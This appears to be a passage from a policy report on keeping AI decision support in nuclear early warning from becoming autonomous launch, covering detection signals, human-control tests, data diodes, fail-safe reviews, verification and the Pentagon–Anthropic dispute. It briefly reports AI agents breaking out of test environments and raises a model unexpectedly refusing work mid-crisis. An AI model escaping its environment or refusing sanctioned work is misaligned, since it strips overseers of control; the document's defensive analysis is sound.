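| Fewer warning officers on duty | Software may have taken over their checks | The military may have cut costs or merged sites |
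| Contracts for software that selects responses or sends launch orders | Engineers may be building the system | Companies exaggerate, and names can be ambiguous, as with China's "early warning platform" for cyber threats |
| Tests or malfunctions in which orders travel without human approval | Part of the path to launch is already automatic | The cause may be an ordinary fault, or the test may concern only communications |

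Horowitz links launch on warning and pre-delegation to fear that AI will make conventional war too fast for leaders to follow. If he is right, a state's adoption of either policy could be an early sign of pressure to automate. It is weaker evidence that the state will automate, because the state might adopt these policies and go no further.

A sign is stronger evidence of automation when it is much more common among states that are automating than among those that are not. If analysts begin with a 2 per cent chance that a state is automating launch, and the state adopts a doctrine that is twice as likely if it is automating, Bayes' theorem raises the chance to only 3.9 per cent. A contract that is 20 times as likely under automation would raise it from 2 per cent to 29 per cent. One specific document about a launch system can therefore be stronger evidence than several general statements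 about speed.

Analysts also have to avoid counting one cause several times. A government afraid of a disarming strike might change its doctrine, delegate authority and shorten its procedures in the same year without automating anything. Because the same fear would explain all three changes, they would not be independent pieces of evidence for an automated system.

An absence of signs that a state is moving to autonomy is not very reassuring. The 1984 Perimeter test looked ordinary to American intelligence. De facto delegation would be harder to detect, because staff could gradually stop questioning the software while the law, the equipment and the number of officers stayed the same. The most useful evidence would be unpublished records of how often staff overruled the software and how long they took to approve its output.

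False positives are also dangerous. Participants in the federation's 2025 meeting warned that states might assume the worst about an adversary's AI and believe the adversary had connected its warning system to automatic launch. A government that mistook a routine software upgrade for such a system might shorten its own launch procedures, which would give the other side's analysts a real reason to worry.

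## Which safeguards could keep decision support from becoming autonomy?

The most useful safeguards would make warning software physically unable to send a launch order and give officers enough evidence and time to reject its warnings. A government can do both without a treaty, but its rivals would struggle to confirm that it had, because they cannot count software the way inspectors once counted warheads.

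A rule that only requires a human in the loop achieves neither. An officer can approve every step after seeing only the software's summary, which satisfies the rule but in practice still delegates the decision to the software. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons*, a report by an international group of scientists on a meeting of 20 specialists in July 2026, calls this "nominal" control. An article in War on the Rocks similarly argues that preventing AI from taking over the weapons "does little to reduce the real risks of unintended nuclear launches".

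### Testing human control

According to Pugwash's report, people have real control only if they understand the system, can challenge its output, have access to independent assessments, and keep the authority and time to reject its advice. Nikita Gryazin, in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), adds that decision-makers must know which assessments came from an AI. A UN report on conventional autonomous weapons, which Su and colleagues cite, includes the ability to interrupt a system or switch it off as part of control. A military could test for each of these conditions.

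| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Can officers see satellite and radar readings that have not passed through the AI? |
| Time to dissent | Can staff finish their checks before the order has to go out? |
| Recorded sources | Can staff trace each statement in a briefing to a sensor, a person or a model? |
| Authority to reject | Can an officer reject the AI's assessment without first proving it wrong? |
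| Working without the AI | Can the same crew handle a simulated attack with the AI switched off? |

Faster software may not give leaders more time to decide. Pugwash's report warns that staff may need the minutes AI saves to check its output. If an AI delivers an assessment four minutes sooner but the checks take five, the leader has a minute less than before. Skipping the checks would save the four minutes, but staff would probably miss any mistake.

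Recording the sources of the false intelligence report about the merchant ship would have helped, because every reader would have known that the analyst had used a chatbot.

An off switch is useful only if people can do the work without the AI. A government that cut its warning staff after installing the AI might have nobody left to take over, and officers who never practised without it would lose the ability to do the work themselves. Regular exercises with the AI switched off would reveal both problems.

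Exercises could also measure how often officers notice the AI's mistakes. If the organisers plant 50 wrong assessments and the crew rejects 40 of them, the crew's true detection rate is probably between 67 and 89 per cent, so even 50 trials give only a rough estimate. The organisers should also plant correct assessments to check that the crew isn't rejecting everything.

### Separating warning from launch

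Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, told a meeting of Nobel laureates in Italy that early-warning algorithms should stay "physically disconnected from nuclear launch authority" (Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). Without a cable or radio link between the two systems, a software error cannot become a launch order by itself, and a hacker who takes over the warning AI cannot use it to reach the missiles.

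AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, which is a reason to prefer a physical barrier. Gryazin argues from OpenAI's incident that assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough, and wants several layers of barriers to keep AI tools away from data and functions they are not authorised to use.

The warning software still needs sensor data, which a one-way data link, or data diode, can supply. One design has a light transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, with no equipment for sending a signal back. The military could use such links to copy radar and satellite readings to the AI while the originals went straight to the officers' displays. A faulty or hacked AI could still give a wrong assessment, but it could not alter the readings that officers compare it with. The drawback is that the AI could not command a radar to scan again, so staff would have to send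 that request another way.

Physical separation prevents a machine from launching without a human, but it does little against de facto delegation. If a false warning persuades the president to launch, he will give the order himself, and the launch system will transmit it as a genuine order.

Pugwash's report also suggests stronger authentication of orders and technical interlocks, which block an action until certain conditions are met. Perimeter's preliminary command served a similar purpose. An update can remove an interlock that exists only in software, so the report proposes restricting silent updates, which change a program without its operators noticing.

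Another barrier is to require two independent forms of sensing, as the United States already tries to do. Suppose a satellite and a radar each give a false alert in 0.1 per cent of periods. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong at once in one period in a million. But if a tenth of the satellite's false alerts have a cause that also affects the radar, the chance becomes:

0.001 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000

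That is 100 times higher, although neither sensor has become less accurate. Software that merges the sensors' readings could be such a shared cause, so officers should compare the two readings before the AI combines them.

If an enemy had already destroyed the radars, a machine programmed to require two sources would fail to respond to a real attack, and one programmed to accept a single source would have no protection against a false alarm. People can at least look for other evidence, such as reports from the radar sites, which is a good reason to leave this judgement to them.

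### Limiting what AI may do

Separation does not prevent function creep. The Federation of American Scientists proposes "firebreaks" that would stop an agency from moving a maintenance or image-sorting tool into decision support without a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation. For example, a commander could not ask a model approved only for summarising messages whether the enemy was about to launch.

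Kimball would go further and ban AI from selecting targets for nuclear war plans or for "adaptive targeting" (changing targets during a war). The ban would prevent software from narrowing the president's options, but it conflicts with what the military wants. General Cotton hoped AI would help produce options within minutes. His successor at Strategic Command, Richard Correll, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help analyse large amounts of data.

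Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also allows for the use of AI in planning, as long as people make the critical decisions. A compromise would let software check plans drafted by people for errors but not choose targets. But if the software rejected 40 of 50 proposed targets as impractical, it would have done much of the choosing, even though a person picked from the remaining ten.

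The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network are trying to work out such limits in more detail, with funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, the project's main page, calls earlier recommendations "tentative and scattershot." The partners plan to produce a menu of specific policies, test them in tabletop exercises for the United States, then ask experts on other nuclear states whether they would work there.

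The page describes a plan of work and gives no results. Kimball's proposals, which he says draw on the research of the project's coordinator, give an early idea of what the menu may contain. Consulting experts on other countries is important because some American safeguards may not work elsewhere. For example, a state with few radars and no warning satellites cannot require two kinds of sensor to agree.

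### Fail-safe reviews and outside testers

A fail-safe review could catch dangers that appear only when several separately approved tools feed the same briefing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes these reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic, and intended to prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised nuclear use.

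The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, argues that AI may undermine assumptions that earlier reviewers could make, namely that systems mostly behaved as designed, that human judgement was central, and that engineers could test the technology adequately. Gryazin wants new reviews to check whether someone could corrupt the data or the output, whether responsibility is clear, and whether people can still interrupt or override automated processes.

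A review also goes out of date when the software changes. A team of officers and software would have to complete 1,500 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate was below 0.2 per cent, by the statistical rule used earlier for warning models. At 100 realistic trials a month, that would take 15 months. If the developer replaced the model every six months, the team would never finish testing a version before the next one arrived. Nuclear staff may therefore have to keep using an older model after a more capable one is available.

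The people who test an AI tool should be independent of the organisation that wants it. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) calls for independent audits of how armed forces use AI in nuclear operations. Testers would need access to secret, isolated systems, and each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. Experts with security clearances from another agency or a weapons laboratory would be a reasonable choice, though a laboratory that builds AI for the military has its own interests.

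The people who operate the AI need vetting too. In the Federation of American Scientists report, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, points to the US Personnel Reliability Program, which vets people who work with nuclear weapons. He acknowledges that the program has had lapses but considers its principle sound for military AI.

Even a thorough review would leave uncertainty. Shanahan notes that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, so he considers exercises and war games crucial but insufficient.

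### More time and better communication

A state can reduce its dependence on fast software by giving itself longer to decide. De-alerting lowers the readiness of nuclear forces so that nobody can launch them within minutes, for example by storing warheads away from missiles. Gryazin argues that this reduces the pressure to act on a warning. De-alerting also makes automation less attractive, since saving two minutes hardly matters if preparing a missile takes a day.

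De-alerting suits a state with a secure second-strike capability. A state with a small, vulnerable force might lose that force before it could put the warheads back on the missiles. Two rivals that had both de-alerted might also race to restore their forces in a crisis, each fearing that the other would finish first.

Crisis channels can prevent an error from spreading to the other side. Gryazin wants governments to test hotlines regularly, include AI incidents in their procedures, and notify one another of exercises with autonomous systems. A government that wrongly believes its own warning software won't know there is an error to report, but it can still ask its rival for an explanation. Asking helps only if the government's nuclear posture leaves time for an answer.

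### Can a rival check?

New START inspectors could count the warheads on a missile because a warhead is a physical object that takes time to move. But a computer could run a decision-support program during an inspection and an automatic launch program an hour later. Inspectors who read the code might also learn how to deceive the system, so a state would have good reason to keep them out. If the system used a machine-learning model, inspectors could not even tell from the code how the model would behave in a war.

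States could instead declare which functions use AI and where a person must approve the next step. Kimball proposes regular reports to a standing group of government experts. States could easily make or falsify such declarations, but analysts could compare them with later contracts, tests and leaks.

Wider support for such declarations may be hard to win. Su and colleagues report that officials from some states without nuclear weapons worry that stressing human control could make a human decision to use the weapons seem legitimate. The United States dropped the principle of human control from the updated version of a 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought other states' support.

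Exchanges on procedures would reveal more. Officers could explain how they validate a warning, who can stop the process, and what happens when the AI's assessment conflicts with the radar data. Gryazin suggests starting with voluntary exchanges on principles of human control, without asking for details of sensitive nuclear systems. He cites the Vienna Document, under which European and other states share military information and announce major exercises. Repeated questions would make a false account harder to sustain, though officers might honestly describe a procedure that crews no longer follow.

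How forces operate in practice is harder to fake. Foreign intelligence agencies may see whether mobile launchers stay in their garrisons, how quickly forces react in exercises, and whether a state keeps its missiles ready to launch. They would learn little about the software this way, but a good deal about how much time people have to question it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these kinds of evidence can differ. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a state has automated launch. If 95 per cent of states that had not automated would promise human control, and 90 per cent of those that had would promise it too, the promise lowers the rival's estimate only to 9.5 per cent. Now suppose that 80 per cent of states that had not automated would keep their forces at low readiness, but only 40 per cent of those that had. Seeing low readiness would lower the estimate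 to:

(0.1 × 0.4) ÷ [(0.1 × 0.4) + (0.9 × 0.8)] ≈ 5.3 per cent

Neither kind of evidence amounts to verification. Pugwash's report argues that governments should still agree early on core norms, including that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Would restraint reward a cheater?

Critics reply that an honest state would restrict its own military AI while a dishonest one gained an advantage. Improve the News, a news digest, summarizes their view that agreements limiting military AI are "fundamentally unverifiable" and that self-imposed limits are therefore "strategically foolish".

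The objection is weak when applied to automated launch, because a government gains little by copying a rival that has secretly automated. If the rival's system has a 0.2 per cent chance each year of launching by mistake, and the government installs an equally unreliable one, the yearly risk of a mistaken launch by either side rises to about 0.4 per cent. The government's own system would do nothing to prevent errors in the rival's, and it would expose the country to retaliation for a strike its leaders never ordered.

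People who otherwise disagree about nuclear weapons accept this reasoning. Peters, who wants commanders to use AI to study escalation, thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. According to Su and colleagues, General Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's strategic missile forces, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", though "currently" leaves room for a change of mind.

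Self-interest restrains a state less reliably when it expects a disarming strike, because its leaders may fear losing their weapons more than losing control of them. It also limits decision support less reliably, because a state that gave up AI in planning might respond more slowly than its enemy in a conventional war. Su and colleagues warn that fear of falling behind may push states to automate further. Governments can therefore rule out automated launch unilaterally much more easily than they can limit AI in planning.

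The European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), a joint statement by five policy networks, points out that a state can strengthen its fail-safe measures without negotiation, a treaty or verification. The signatories include a former head of India's nuclear forces command and a former Pakistani army chief. India would be less likely to start a war by accident if it separated its warning software from its launch system, even if Pakistan did nothing. De-alerting, by contrast, could leave a state worse off if its rival cheated.

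### Limits set by AI companies

AI companies can also restrict how armed forces use their models. In February 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, which makes Claude, over its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic enforced these restrictions through its contract and safeguards built into the models, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use the models "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that frontier AI was "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

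The Pentagon set a deadline, and its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. Anthropic did not give way. It complained that the proposed compromise would let the military disregard the safeguards "at will" (Fortune, 2026).

The dispute touched on nuclear war through missile defence. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Amodei in early December whether Anthropic would refuse to help stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. People familiar with the administration said Amodei told him to check with the company during such an attack. A defence official gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) a similar account, but described an ICBM and placed the meeting in January.

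Anthropic disputes that it would have stood in the way. Its spokesperson told NBC News that every version of its proposed contract would have let its models "support missile defense and similar uses" (*Anthropic offered Pentagon the ability to use AI systems for missile defense*). Michael said the dispute followed a debate about Golden Dome (SecurityWeek, *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*). These on-the-record statements connect the dispute to missile defense, and none mentions using Claude to decide on or order a nuclear strike.

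Whatever Amodei said, the hypothetical shows why a supplier's limits need to be clear in advance. Nobody can negotiate with a company while a missile is in flight, and a model that unexpectedly refused to work could violate the "always" half of the always/never rule. PPC Land reports that Michael also said law and Pentagon policy already prohibited the uses Anthropic feared. If so, the company's restrictions would matter mainly after a change in government policy.

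The Pentagon can easily get around a single company's restrictions by buying from someone else. Michael said he needed a "reliable, steady partner" to work with him on autonomy, according to The Republic. A supplier may also be unable to see what the military does with its model on an isolated, secret network. Oliver Meier concludes in *Want to prevent nuclear war caused by AI?* (European Leadership Network, 2026) that governments have to regulate the technology because companies will not restrain themselves. He cites Anthropic's support for the American war against Iran despite its dispute with the Pentagon.

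Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' February meeting still wanted frontier AI companies to rule out the use of their models in nuclear launch authority. If every major company did so, a government would have fewer alternatives, though it could still build its own model or adapt one that anyone can download. The commitment would also leave out the specialised software that defence contractors write, such as Northrop Grumman's filter for missile tracks. Early warning depends far more on such software than on chatbots.
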